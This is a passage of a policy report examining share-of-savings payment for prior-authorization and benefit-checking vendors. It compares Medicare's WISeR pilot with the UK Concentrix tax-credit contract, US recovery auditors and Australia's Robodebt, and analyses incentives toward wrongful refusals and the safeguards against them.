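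D is a discount for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the proportion of claims for the treatment in that state that the usual contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025.

The 0.25 is the payment rate, which the guide sets at 25% for all treatments and states. Some accounts of WISeR give rates of 10% to 20%. These may describe the earlier terms, because CMS changed the payment method through an amendment to the vendors' agreements, which it added to the guide in December 2025.

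Q is the quality multiplier. CMS scores each vendor every quarter and reduces all its fees for that quarter if the score is low. The table shows the fee for one refusal with an invented benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 3%. After the discount, Medicare counts $3,880 as saved, and 25% of that is $970.

| Vendor's quality score | Multiplier | Fee for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 100% | $970 |
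| 60–84% | 95% | $921.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $873 |

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. If the doctor has already provided the treatment and the vendor rejects the bill, CMS uses the amount Medicare would have paid instead of the benchmark.

CMS settles the fees at least 120 days after each quarter ends, so it can exclude refusals the vendor has since reversed. It may pay half of the expected total earlier, without applying the quality multiplier. If a patient or doctor wins an appeal after the vendor has received its fee, CMS takes the fee back (recoupment).

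The formula counts the whole benchmark as saved, without subtracting the cost of whatever the patient has instead, such as painkillers or a different operation. CMS may monitor these alternatives as signs of poor quality, but they do not affect the savings used to calculate the fee. Booked savings can therefore exceed what Medicare actually saves, even if every refusal is correct.

### What a wrongful refusal earns

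If nobody challenges a wrongful refusal, the vendor earns the same fee as for a correct one. In the example, a vendor with the worst possible quality score still receives $873 for the wrongful refusal, $97 less than a vendor with a top score.

The quality cut costs the vendor more than that comparison suggests, because it applies to all of the vendor's refusals. Suppose a vendor with a top score makes 1,000 correct refusals in a quarter and earns $970,000. If its score fell below 60%, it would need to add 112 unchallenged wrongful refusals to earn more than before, or 53 if its score fell only to the middle band. Once a vendor is in the lowest band, additional wrongful refusals do not reduce the multiplier further.

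The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out how small these cuts are in September 2026, after suing CMS for its records. CMS also has stronger sanctions, including withholding payment, demanding a corrective action plan and expelling a vendor from the pilot. A vendor could lose several years of income if CMS caught it, so the deterrent depends much more on how closely CMS monitors refusals than on the quality multiplier.

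### Testing CMS's safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that several rules discourage wrongful refusals. The requirement for a clinician to review each refusal probably prevents some. Healthcare Dive reports that EFF's lawsuit cited newspaper figures from Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or 58%. If software produced the first result, the reviewers clearly did not just endorse it.

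But these clinicians work for the vendor, and EFF notes that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. The final refusal rate of 16% in Texas was also twice the national rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Original Medicare. Some difference is expected because CMS picked treatments it believed doctors overuse.

Audits are potentially the most valuable safeguard. CMS checks whether vendors' decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, so someone other than the vendor is looking for wrongful refusals. The results count towards the quality score, but so does speed, so a vendor might offset some of its errors by deciding quickly. In June 2026, members of Congress were still asking when CMS would release the audits, Healthcare Dive reported. House Democrats complained in a letter that month that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. Suzan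 DelBene, 2026).

CMS also argues that unlimited resubmissions encourage vendors to decide correctly the first time, because the vendor has to pay for each new review. Whether this works depends on the price of the treatment. Suppose that an automatic approval costs the vendor almost nothing and each review by a clinician costs $100. Wrongly refusing the $4,000 treatment costs the vendor $100 and earns it $970 if the doctor gives up. If the doctor resubmits once and wins, the vendor earns nothing and spends another $100. On average, refusing is more profitable than approving unless more than 81% of doctors resubmit and win.

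For a $400 treatment, the fee would be $97, so a wrongful refusal would lose money even if nobody challenged it. The safeguard is therefore weakest for expensive treatments. CMS chose treatments that cost more than the review, since checking cheaper ones would not save money.

Resubmitting also takes up doctors' time. In Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, a page of questions from users, doctors' offices asked why they had to send every document again and why Virtix could not notify them of decisions by fax or email. By August, according to Virtix's *WISeR Model*, its website filled in resubmissions automatically.

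CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* limits the vendor to one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits. But it counts a request as new if it comes from a different doctor, or if at least 120 days have passed since the first decision. If a patient sought a second opinion and was refused again, the vendor could therefore earn a second fee. If the first doctor resubmitted after the 120 days and was approved, the vendor could apparently keep its fee for the original refusal, even though Medicare would then pay for the treatment. The 120 days run from the decision, so a late letter leaves the doctor less time to resubmit within that period.

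The rule that a successful appeal cancels the fee has a similar gap, because most people are unlikely to appeal. KFF's figures showed that few patients appeal even in Medicare Advantage, where they can do so before treatment. Original Medicare patients in the pilot must receive the treatment before they can appeal, without knowing who will pay for it. When they win, the vendor returns its fee but pays no separate fine, although a pattern of errors can lower its quality score or lead to stronger sanctions.

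An exemption scheme may do more for patients whose doctors have a good record. Since mid-2026, vendors have had to stop routine reviews for doctors who submitted at least ten requests and won approval for 90% or more. Vendors may lower this threshold but not raise it. Virtix chose 80%, so it gives up possible fees on up to one in five of those doctors' requests. A vendor that only wanted more refusals would be unlikely to do this, though Virtix also had reason to want a lighter workload, because CMS had criticised it for slow responses.

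### Does anyone check for bias?

CMS's selection criteria cover fairness only in general terms. Vendors must comply with laws against disability discrimination, and CMS asked them on the application form how they would manage "potential adverse effects of automation and AI". It also asked for an estimate of savings, but not for error rates by race, sex, age, disability or income.

The published quality measures cover accuracy, speed, the experiences of doctors and patients, and later health outcomes, but CMS does not describe any comparison between groups of patients. The guide tells vendors to apply documentation requirements uniformly "to ensure fairness and standardization". Uniform requirements could still disadvantage patients whose doctors have few office staff. Hospitals in Washington have reported hiring people to handle the extra paperwork, and a small practice may not be able to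 afford more staff.

EFF has obtained all six vendors' agreements and the guidebook that CMS used to choose between applicants. On its case page, EFF writes that it is unclear whether WISeR has any safeguards against algorithmic bias. According to GAO, the American Medical Association warned CMS before the launch that biased training data could lead vendors to flag some groups of patients unfairly. CMS could test for this by breaking down its audit results by patient group, since the audits already check for incorrect decisions.

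### The first months

The records CMS released show problems within weeks of the launch. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Neither fact proves that the refusals were wrong. A new programme receives many incomplete requests, and a vendor can refuse one for missing documents even if the patient needs the treatment. An outsider would also need the total number of requests to calculate a refusal rate for the whole pilot.

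Vendors often missed the 72-hour deadline, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. However, they did not control the whole process, because each request needs a tracking number from Medicare's claims system. According to the guide, this should take 24 to 36 hours, but one provider in Ohio reported waiting more than a month and a half.

The most detailed evidence comes from letters that CMS sent to four of the vendors. EFF published the letters in October, as part of a release that Cohen and Guariglia describe in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). The table draws on Hanson's summary in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

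| Date in 2026 | Vendor | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal had missed its extended deadline of 5 February |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters |
| 17 March | Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned the pattern of refusals |

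CMS ordered Innovaccer to produce a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold its payments. It later ordered a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* describes a patient who needed more than two months to overturn a wrongful refusal.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the other vendors, blamed its shortened preparation period. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

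Zyter's distinction between technical problems and clinical reviews matters less to a patient than to a vendor. The decision may be medically sound, but a patient who never receives a letter cannot find out why the vendor refused the treatment, and the doctor does not know what to correct, so in practice neither can contest it.

In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. The hospitals earn money from these procedures, and the survey did not follow individual patients, so it is better evidence of delays than of harm.

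Other accounts do describe harm. In feedback from March, medical staff in Ohio described patients who waited for answers while in severe pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients had called the trial "horrendous". These reports show that some patients suffered, but not how many or whether the vendors should have approved their treatment.

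CMS says it is monitoring the vendors closely. In April, Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, promised corrective action if any part of WISeR created "inappropriate barriers to access". The letters partly support him, since CMS identified several problems within two months and demanded changes.

### Was it the payment or the rushed launch?

CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it six months later. It named the vendors only eight weeks before the launch. With about a month left, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS refused to postpone, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

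Automatic approvals earn a vendor nothing, so Innovaccer planned to work without income from prior authorization. The long waits in Ohio are therefore poor evidence that the savings-based fee leads vendors to obstruct care. A vendor does not earn more by answering late, and slow decisions can lower its quality score. The missing portals and letters are also easier to explain by haste than by the fee.

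The payment terms may still have contributed. Vendors pay for staff, software and letters themselves, and receive their first income months later. They receive nothing for an approval, however quickly they provide it. This gives them a reason to keep their staff small, especially before they know how many refusals will qualify for a fee. A vendor on a fixed price would have a similar reason to cut costs, so this part of the incentive is not specific to sharing savings.

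High refusal rates fit the fee explanation better than haste, and CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals. But unfamiliar forms and real overuse could also produce high rates. If haste was the main cause, refusals and reversals should become less common as vendors and doctors gain experience. Wrongful refusals should persist if the main cause was the fee, particularly for expensive treatments and for doctors who rarely resubmit.

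The pilot's design makes these explanations difficult to separate because each state has a different vendor and all six vendors are paid under the same formula. CMS could have learned more by having the usual contractors review the same treatments in some states and reimbursing their costs. Comparing audited errors between the two groups would then have shown whether the share-of-savings fee made a difference.

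### Fewer treatments

The evidence on how much care patients received is better. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that compared electronic health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and their use of the other targeted services studied was nearly 20% lower. The differences were largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

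The researchers could not tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The narrowing suggests that some of the early fall may have come from delays or from doctors learning the new rules. The study cannot isolate the effect of the fee, because prior authorization had also been followed by lower spending when the usual contractors ran it.

Some of the decline may come from doctors who no longer request a treatment because they expect a refusal or want to avoid the paperwork. The vendor earns no fee when a doctor doesn't submit a request, but the patient also has no refusal to challenge, and CMS has none to audit. Monitoring that starts with refused requests would miss these patients, even if some of them needed the treatment.

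### GAO, Congress and the budget

On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing the WISeR pilot to Congress before it took effect. The US health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot did not change what Medicare covers. GAO disagreed because the notice effectively gave vendors the power to decide which claims Medicare pays. The usual contractors still process the claims but must follow the vendors' decisions.

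GAO also reasoned that the vendors' use of AI and their pay could affect whether Medicare approves a claim, and that this was enough to make the notice a rule that Congress should have received. It based its decision on possible effects because Congress is supposed to receive such rules before anyone can observe what they do. GAO did not find that vendors had wrongly refused treatment.

Opponents in Congress have failed to stop the pilot. On 16 July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Some Republicans have opposed the pilot too. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary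 spending law that left the pilot running.

CMS has said it may add vendors, regions and services in later years. An internal planning document from June 2025, released to EFF, includes cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. Some of these would require urgent decisions, but CMS excluded emergency care from the first phase because delays could endanger patients. Congress will have another chance to cut off the pilot's funding when the temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, before Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

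## How did earlier share-of-savings contracts turn out?

WISeR is too new to show how a share-of-savings contract works over several years, but two older schemes ran long enough to judge. In the UK, a company checked tax credit claims in return for a percentage of the savings. It wrongly stopped or cut thousands of families' payments, and still lost money. In the US, auditors earned a percentage of the Medicare payments they corrected. They saved the government many times what they cost, and a detailed study found no sign that patients suffered.

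### Why the UK tax authority wanted outside help

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, paid tax credits to about 4.4 million low-income families. In 2010-11, error and fraud cost it an estimated £2.3 billion, or 8.1% of spending, against a target of 5%. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) reports that HMRC thought it would need more than 1,000 extra staff to reach even a looser target of 5.5%. HMRC's chief executive, Jon Thompson, later told MPs that hiring its own staff had not been an option, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017).

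In 2013, HMRC ran a nine-week pilot in which one company checked claims for a fixed fee and another dealt with claimants. The first got 70% of its decisions right, and the second answered 68% of calls. HMRC concluded that private companies could provide extra capacity. For the full contract, it chose to pay by results, which the pilot had not tested, because this would move the financial risk to the vendor.

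In May 2014, HMRC signed a three-year contract with Concentrix, a US-owned business services company. HMRC expected the contract to save £1.03 billion by March 2017, in return for fees of £55 million to £75 million.

### How Concentrix chose and checked claims

HMRC's predictive software picked out claims that looked doubtful. Concentrix then compared them with outside records, such as credit reference data. Unusually high childcare costs raised suspicion, for example, as did a joint bank account if the claimant had declared no partner. Concentrix's known methods were data matching and statistical screening rather than machine learning, and its staff made the decisions.

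The people Concentrix selected had 30 days to send evidence. During the annual renewals, when Concentrix did most of its checks, claimants had to prove their awards were correct. If their documents went missing, Concentrix could stop their payments.

The matches could be badly wrong. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), a father describes losing his tax credits because a previous tenant's name was still linked to his address. In another case, the suspected second adult was the claimant's daughter, who had just turned 18 and whom her mother had already told HMRC about.

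### The fee and the checks

Concentrix earned 3.9% of the savings from its work, or up to 6.9% if savings passed certain thresholds. HMRC counted as savings both the overpayments it could recover and an estimate of the future overpayments it had prevented. Concentrix was to earn nothing from a decision that a claimant later overturned.

HMRC had foreseen in its business case that the vendor might increase its profits at the expense of service. To prevent this, HMRC reviewed a random sample of at least 10% of decisions each month and paid commission in proportion to their accuracy. If 90% of the sample passed, Concentrix received 90% of its commission. Concentrix missed the 97% target in every month but one.

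The contract also set 32 performance indicators, including one for answering 90% of calls within five minutes. Others covered post, complaints and data security, and some measured the savings themselves. For example, checks for undeclared partners had to find error or fraud in at least 25% of cases and prevent an average loss of £7,350. A minimum success rate can protect claimants by discouraging speculative checks, but a vendor can also meet it by stopping more awards, including correct ones.

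For the accuracy check, reviewers asked whether Concentrix had followed HMRC's procedures and reached the right result from the claimant's evidence. If a family's documents had gone missing, a decision to stop the award could apparently pass the check even though the family was entitled to the money.

### A higher fee after a bad first year

Between November 2014 and September 2015, Concentrix met only 104 of 242 monthly performance indicators. In July 2015, it answered 4.8% of calls within five minutes. HMRC withheld three of the five early payments, which were supposed to fund the work until Concentrix began earning commission.

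Savings were also lower than expected, so Concentrix earned £3.1 million in commission in the first year. In May 2015, it told HMRC that the contract was unprofitable. Accountancy Age's *HMRC claims extra £100m generated from Concentrix tie-up* (2015) reported that Lin Homer, then HMRC's chief executive, defended the contract to MPs that September, saying it had brought in £100 million that HMRC would not otherwise have collected. A month later, HMRC raised the commission to 11% of all savings.

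In return, HMRC could now deduct up to 10% of the commission for poor handling of calls and post. Concentrix had to open its accounts and produce a plan to correct any serious failure. HMRC dropped the targets for success rates and average savings, and concentrated on one indicator for accuracy, one for calls and two for post. It also cut the team that managed Concentrix's performance from 120 people in August 2015 to 42 a year later. Many of those who left had been training Concentrix's staff or connecting its computers, and HMRC had planned some of the cuts from the start.

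MPs on the Public Accounts Committee asked why HMRC would pay more for failure. Thompson, who was not involved in the decision, replied that the alternative was to end the contract after one year, and that a vendor making no return would want to leave. Cancelling would also have left a gap in the public finances. In March 2016, the government still expected £405 million in savings.

HMRC raised the vendor's reward for savings, so the fee on a case that saved £7,350 went from £287 to £809, whether or not the family was entitled to the money. The increase made some sense, because a vendor that is losing money has a strong reason to save on call centre staff, and Nick Lodge, the HMRC director responsible for tax credits, pointed out that service improved for several months afterwards. But HMRC could have paid for extra call staff directly, without making wrongful refusals more profitable.

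### August 2016

For the 2016 renewals, Concentrix narrowed about 1.5 million records to 324,000 investigations. Philip Cassidy, its senior vice-president, read MPs an email in which HMRC replied that it would "expect a higher return than you're forecasting" from the same cases. So the pressure to find more savings came from HMRC as well as from the fee.

Concentrix planned to close 30,000 cases a week at the busiest time, but closed an average of 6,200 a week between May and July. By 1 August, it had left evidence from 103,000 claimants unprocessed for more than 30 days. In the second week of August, HMRC's computers automatically stopped payments to 45,000 people under investigation who had missed the renewal deadline, more than twice as many as Concentrix had expected. An IT failure then locked Concentrix's staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours. In the week from 15 August, Concentrix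 received 48,000 calls and left 19,000 unanswered.

Three of the four claimants who spoke to the Work and Pensions Committee had gone without tax credits for six or seven weeks. One, a disabled mother of two, spent almost 20 hours on the phone and had to send her evidence three times. Another took out a payday loan. HMRC refused to repay her missing money as a lump sum and instead slightly increased her weekly payments, which reduced her housing benefit by £200 a month. The fourth, who chaired a charity and belonged to a political party, contacted politicians and a BBC journalist and got his payments back the following week.

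HMRC announced on 13 September that it would not extend the contract. It took back 181,000 unfinished cases, which occupied an average of 670 of its own staff for two months. The two sides ended the contract in November.

### How many decisions were wrong?

Concentrix investigated 948,000 cases and stopped or changed 108,000 awards. By December 2016, HMRC and Concentrix had dealt with 42,000 requests for reconsideration, the internal review that comes before a tribunal. About 35,000 succeeded, which is 85% of the challenged decisions and 32% of all the awards Concentrix stopped or changed.

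The 32% probably underestimates wrongful refusals, because it counts every unchallenged decision as correct. The 85% would be too high, since people with a good case were more likely to ask for a review. Reconsideration also allowed claimants to send new evidence, so some original decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence then available, though the families still went without money they were due.

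Taxation's *HMRC agrees changes to checking process* (2017) gives figures that look worse, though they evidently cover a different set of cases. It reports that 36,000 of the 59,000 people whose benefits Concentrix stopped or cut asked for a reconsideration, and that 87% of them won, which means more than half of the decisions were overturned. MPs worried that the difficult procedure had put off others with a good case, and HMRC agreed to review the decisions that nobody had appealed.

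Concentrix reconsidered its own decisions until HMRC stepped in. In July 2016 the Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the government on benefits, warned that this arrangement gave Concentrix staff a reason not to overturn those decisions. However, nearly three-quarters of the reconsiderations from the 2015 checks succeeded, so the fee did not keep Concentrix from admitting mistakes. The bigger problem was that Concentrix stopped payments first and was then slow to look at the evidence.

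### What HMRC paid and what it saved

| Payment to Concentrix | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commission | £23.1 million |
| Fees linked to decisions that claimants had overturned | £6.9 million |
| Cases that Concentrix left unfinished | £1.3 million |
| Subcontractor and extra IT costs | £1.2 million |
| Total | £32.5 million |

HMRC deducted £3.5 million for poor performance, about 15% of the commission it paid. Of this, £2.8 million was for inaccurate decisions and £0.7 million was for poor service on calls and post.

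The £6.9 million is almost twice as large as all the deductions. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, the contract barred Concentrix from keeping fees for overturned decisions, but HMRC agreed to let it keep them as part of the deal to end the contract. HMRC could have given three months' notice, which would probably have been expensive, or declared a breach of contract and risked a long court case. It considered a negotiated exit, which required Concentrix's cooperation, the quickest solution for claimants.

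Claimants received £86,815 in compensation for their complaints, on top of their reinstated payments.

The National Audit Office puts the savings at £193 million, after subtracting £30 million for the checks that HMRC's staff could not do while they worked on Concentrix's cases. This is less than a fifth of the original estimate but still about £6 for each pound HMRC paid. Thompson told MPs that the contract would look like value for money to the finance minister but had been terrible for claimants, and that he would not do it again. The recorded savings may include money from families who were entitled to it but never challenged the decision.

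### Concentrix's side

Concentrix said it lost £20.5 million on the contract. Cassidy told MPs that HMRC's data and the pilot had led the company to expect more fraud and error than it found. He said calls in August 2016 were more than four times what the joint plan had assumed, because HMRC stopped 45,000 payments within about a week. The year before, HMRC had spread the equivalent cut-off over six weeks. Concentrix asked HMRC for trained staff to help, but they arrived after the worst had passed. Cassidy also criticised the rule that claimants had to prove their awards were right.

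HMRC replied that the six-week period in 2015 was an exception made at Concentrix's request, and that Concentrix hadn't asked for it again. The National Audit Office faulted both HMRC and Concentrix but gave considerable weight to the backlog. People are more likely to renew on time if someone contacts them during a check, so fewer would have lost their payments if Concentrix had kept to its plan.

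They also disagreed about staffing. HMRC's records show that the call centre peaked at the equivalent of 146 full-time staff, compared with a planned 189. Cassidy objected that these figures counted only time spent on calls, and said Concentrix had provided 579 people in August, 70 more than it had promised. The contract set no minimum number of call centre staff, so it couldn't settle the matter.

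The share-of-savings fee was only one cause of these failures. The companies in the pilot, one of them on a fixed fee, had also made many mistakes and missed many calls. But the fee made matters worse. Because savings were low, Concentrix did not earn enough to cover its costs, and HMRC responded by paying it more for each pound it withheld.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

The US scheme began with a similar complaint about waste. Medicare pays hospitals much more for a short inpatient stay than for keeping a patient under observation, even though the care is often similar. Since 2011, Medicare has allowed private firms called recovery audit contractors to check whether inpatient stays were necessary and reclaim the money if they were not. Four firms, each in a different region, earned 9% to 12.5% of the payments they corrected, after any appeals.

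Each firm ran its own algorithm on hospitals' claims to find suspicious ones. The techniques were secret, so it is unclear whether the algorithms used machine learning. In 95% of audits of inpatient stays, a nurse or other professional then read the patient's records. In 2011, these reviews found nothing wrong in 57% of cases, an overpayment in 37% and an underpayment in 6%. RTI's *Medicare billing audits* points out that judgements could differ because Medicare's rules are sometimes vague about what counts as medically necessary.

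The sums reclaimed grew from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. Hospitals complained that the auditors were too aggressive. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing *Program integrity oversight of recovery audit contractors* (2013), a senator described a Montana hospital that had spent nearly $1 million in a year because of the audits.

Hospitals filed many appeals. Shi's *Appendix to “Monitoring for Waste”* (2023) reports that appeals to administrative judges rose by 500% between 2011 and 2013, and that 800,000 were waiting by mid-2014. Medicare then offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amounts if they dropped all their appeals, and they gave up almost 350,000 appeals in exchange for $1.5 billion. Medicare made the offer to clear the backlog, so the 68% does not measure how often the auditors were wrong.

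Medicare also limited what the auditors could do. From 2013, they could no longer question the need for a stay if the patient's time in hospital spanned two midnights. In 2014, Medicare paused almost all the audits. They resumed in late 2015, but the auditors could review far fewer cases.

### Did the audits work?

Hospitals that admit many patients unnecessarily are likely to attract more audits, so simply comparing heavily audited hospitals with others would be misleading. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, instead compared how hospitals on opposite sides of a border between two auditors' regions, each within 100 miles of it, changed after 2011. One hospital in Oklahoma, for example, had 1.4% of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.4%. To measure how aggressive each auditor was, Shi used the audit rate of other hospitals in the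 same state instead of the hospital's own.

For each extra percentage point of admissions that auditors checked in 2011, hospitals admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Short stays, which Medicare was most concerned about, fell by 4.6%, while longer stays hardly changed. Shi estimates that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. Extending the results to all hospitals, which requires strong assumptions, implies savings of about $9 billion between 2011 and 2015.

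In the main estimate, 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals avoided and 11% from payments that auditors reclaimed. The auditors earned no fee on the avoided admissions. Concentrix's fee, by contrast, covered estimated future savings.

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-off rise in 2011, when hospitals paid for things such as software that helps doctors judge whether an admission meets Medicare's rules. The spending probably didn't come mainly from answering auditors' letters, because the rise ended before the audits did.

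Shi used the two-midnight rule to find out whether patients suffered. A patient who reaches the emergency department at 1am has to stay almost a full day longer to pass two midnights than one who arrives at 11pm, so once the rule began, hospitals had more reason to fear an audit if they admitted the later patient. Shi compared Florida patients who arrived in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after, using data from both before and after the rule took effect.

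Among later arrivals, the share admitted to hospital fell by 0.7 percentage points, and the share kept under observation rose by the same amount. Admissions of moderately severe cases fell by as much as a quarter. Yet patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the groups where admissions fell most.

This is strong evidence that the audits saved money mainly by preventing unnecessary admissions. But a return to hospital is a rough measure of health that misses pain or worry a patient put up with at home. The Florida data did not include deaths. A separate check of Medicare records found no increase in deaths within 30 days, though Shi treats that result as only suggestive because the records identify emergency visits unreliably. Most of the patients who missed out on admission stayed in the hospital under observation, so they still received care.

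All four firms earned a percentage, so the study measures the effect of the audits rather than the effect of the fee. Salaried auditors might have achieved the same savings. Shi suggests that some firms may have audited less because they had negotiated lower fees, but the study doesn't test this.

### Why the results differed

| | Concentrix | Recovery auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 3.9%, later 11%, of estimated savings | 9–12.5% of corrected payments |
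| Who lost money through a mistake | Low-income families | Hospitals |
| Who first reviewed a challenge | Concentrix | The auditor |
| Evidence on harm | Successful challenges and complaints | Hospital visits, including by patients nobody audited |

The recovery audit and Concentrix schemes had similar fees by the end, and both let the vendor review its own decisions first. The biggest difference was that hospitals paid for the auditors' mistakes, while families paid for Concentrix's. Recovery auditors questioned a stay after the hospital had treated the patient, whereas WISeR's vendors usually decide beforehand. At the peak, the auditors reclaimed an average of $1 million a year from each hospital, about 3% of its Medicare inpatient income. Concentrix's mistakes cost families income they used for food and rent, typically for six to eight weeks by the company's estimate.

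Hospitals also had the resources to fight back, including medical records, specialist staff and a national association that helped them sue. Tax credit claimants had to keep calling at their own expense, and one of those who spoke to MPs had relied on a Facebook group for advice.

Deterrence also affects hospitals and individual claimants differently. A hospital can respond to audits by learning which admissions are unnecessary, but a single parent can't stop a credit agency from linking her address to a stranger. If the checks discourage her from claiming, the government keeps money she was entitled to. Shi's finding that deterrence produced most of the savings is therefore not a reason to expect the same benefit from checks on individual claimants.

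The evidence on Concentrix is also weaker than Shi's. Shi could follow patients whom hospitals had decided not to admit, but HMRC did not record how long people went without money before it reinstated their awards. Most of Concentrix's unchallenged decisions may have been correct, but someone would have to reopen the cases to find out.

In both countries, the side with more bargaining power got the terms changed. Concentrix obtained a higher fee within five months of telling HMRC that the contract was unprofitable. Hospitals won a pause in the audits about three years after the checks on short stays began. The pause probably spared them some mistaken demands, but it also halted checks that had been saving money. Admissions still had not rebounded by the end of 2015, perhaps because hospitals kept using their new software, or because they knew auditors could later review three years of claims.

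## What happens when savings are budgeted before a system is tested?

When HMRC considered ending its contract with Concentrix early, it faced a gap in the public finances because the government had already counted the savings. A government can create the same problem before it has a working system, by budgeting for savings from one that nobody has tested. Problems with the system then threaten the budget too.

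Suppose a welfare agency expects new software to recover £100 million by charging 50,000 people £2,000 each, and a trial shows that 40% of the debts are wrong. If the trial comes before the savings are budgeted, the agency loses the proposal and the finance ministry looks for savings elsewhere. If it comes afterwards, somebody has to make up a £40 million shortfall. An agency that runs no trial has no shortfall to report that year, and if a court later orders refunds, a different minister may have to find the money. Asking for legal advice carries a similar risk, because a lawyer may say that parliament has to change the law first, and the budget would lose the savings expected in the meantime.

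When savings are budgeted before a system is tested, officials have a reason not to look for problems, though nothing forces them to ignore the ones they find. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran largely in-house, is the best-documented example of this pressure. Michigan's MiDAS system, which a vendor built, had similar failures, but their link to savings is less certain. Both cases mainly involve written rules and data matching rather than machine learning.

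### Robodebt's savings came before its pilot

People on Australian benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers gave the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more specific pay records.

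In 2014, the branch responsible for these checks was under pressure to do more of them, and its staff proposed automating the work. The government had won office promising to control spending. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the May 2015 budget counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt. The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. A cabinet committee had approved the plan in March, before the first pilot ran in May and June.

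The department had little basis for its forecast. It seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies must include many debts. But a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, and staff had probably already recovered most of the money when they reviewed the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year.

### How averaging creates a false debt

The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. But employers gave the tax office one figure for a whole period of work, and they could list that period as the full financial year even if the person had worked for only part of it. Robodebt's software divided the figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

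In this example, which uses invented rates, a student's full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit starts to fall, and then loses 50 cents of it for each extra dollar. She earns A$1,200 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing, then earns nothing from January to June and claims the full benefit. Her employer reports A$15,600 for the year, an average of A$600 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

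| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$250 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates an overpayment of A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, or A$3,250 in total. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$3,575.

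Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and the law allowed it in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used it, and usually only if the person agreed and other evidence suggested a steady income. An expert who wrote a report for the commission explains in an Austaxpolicy article that students were especially unlikely to fit the assumption of steady income, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The errors therefore fell hardest on people with irregular work, which made the scheme unfair as well as inaccurate.

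### Removing the staff

The commission says that removing staff from the process was critical to the predicted savings. People received a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter so that people would have to use the website, and managers told compliance officers to send people there.

If someone didn't reply, the software averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt. Some people logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was often correct, and the software averaged that too, without warning them of the consequences. Others tried to disprove the figure but no longer had the evidence. The demands went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

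The most obvious missing safeguard was a way for people to contest decisions, and in this case there is direct evidence that officials left it out to save money. The commission found that minimising contact with staff was "vital to the anticipated savings".

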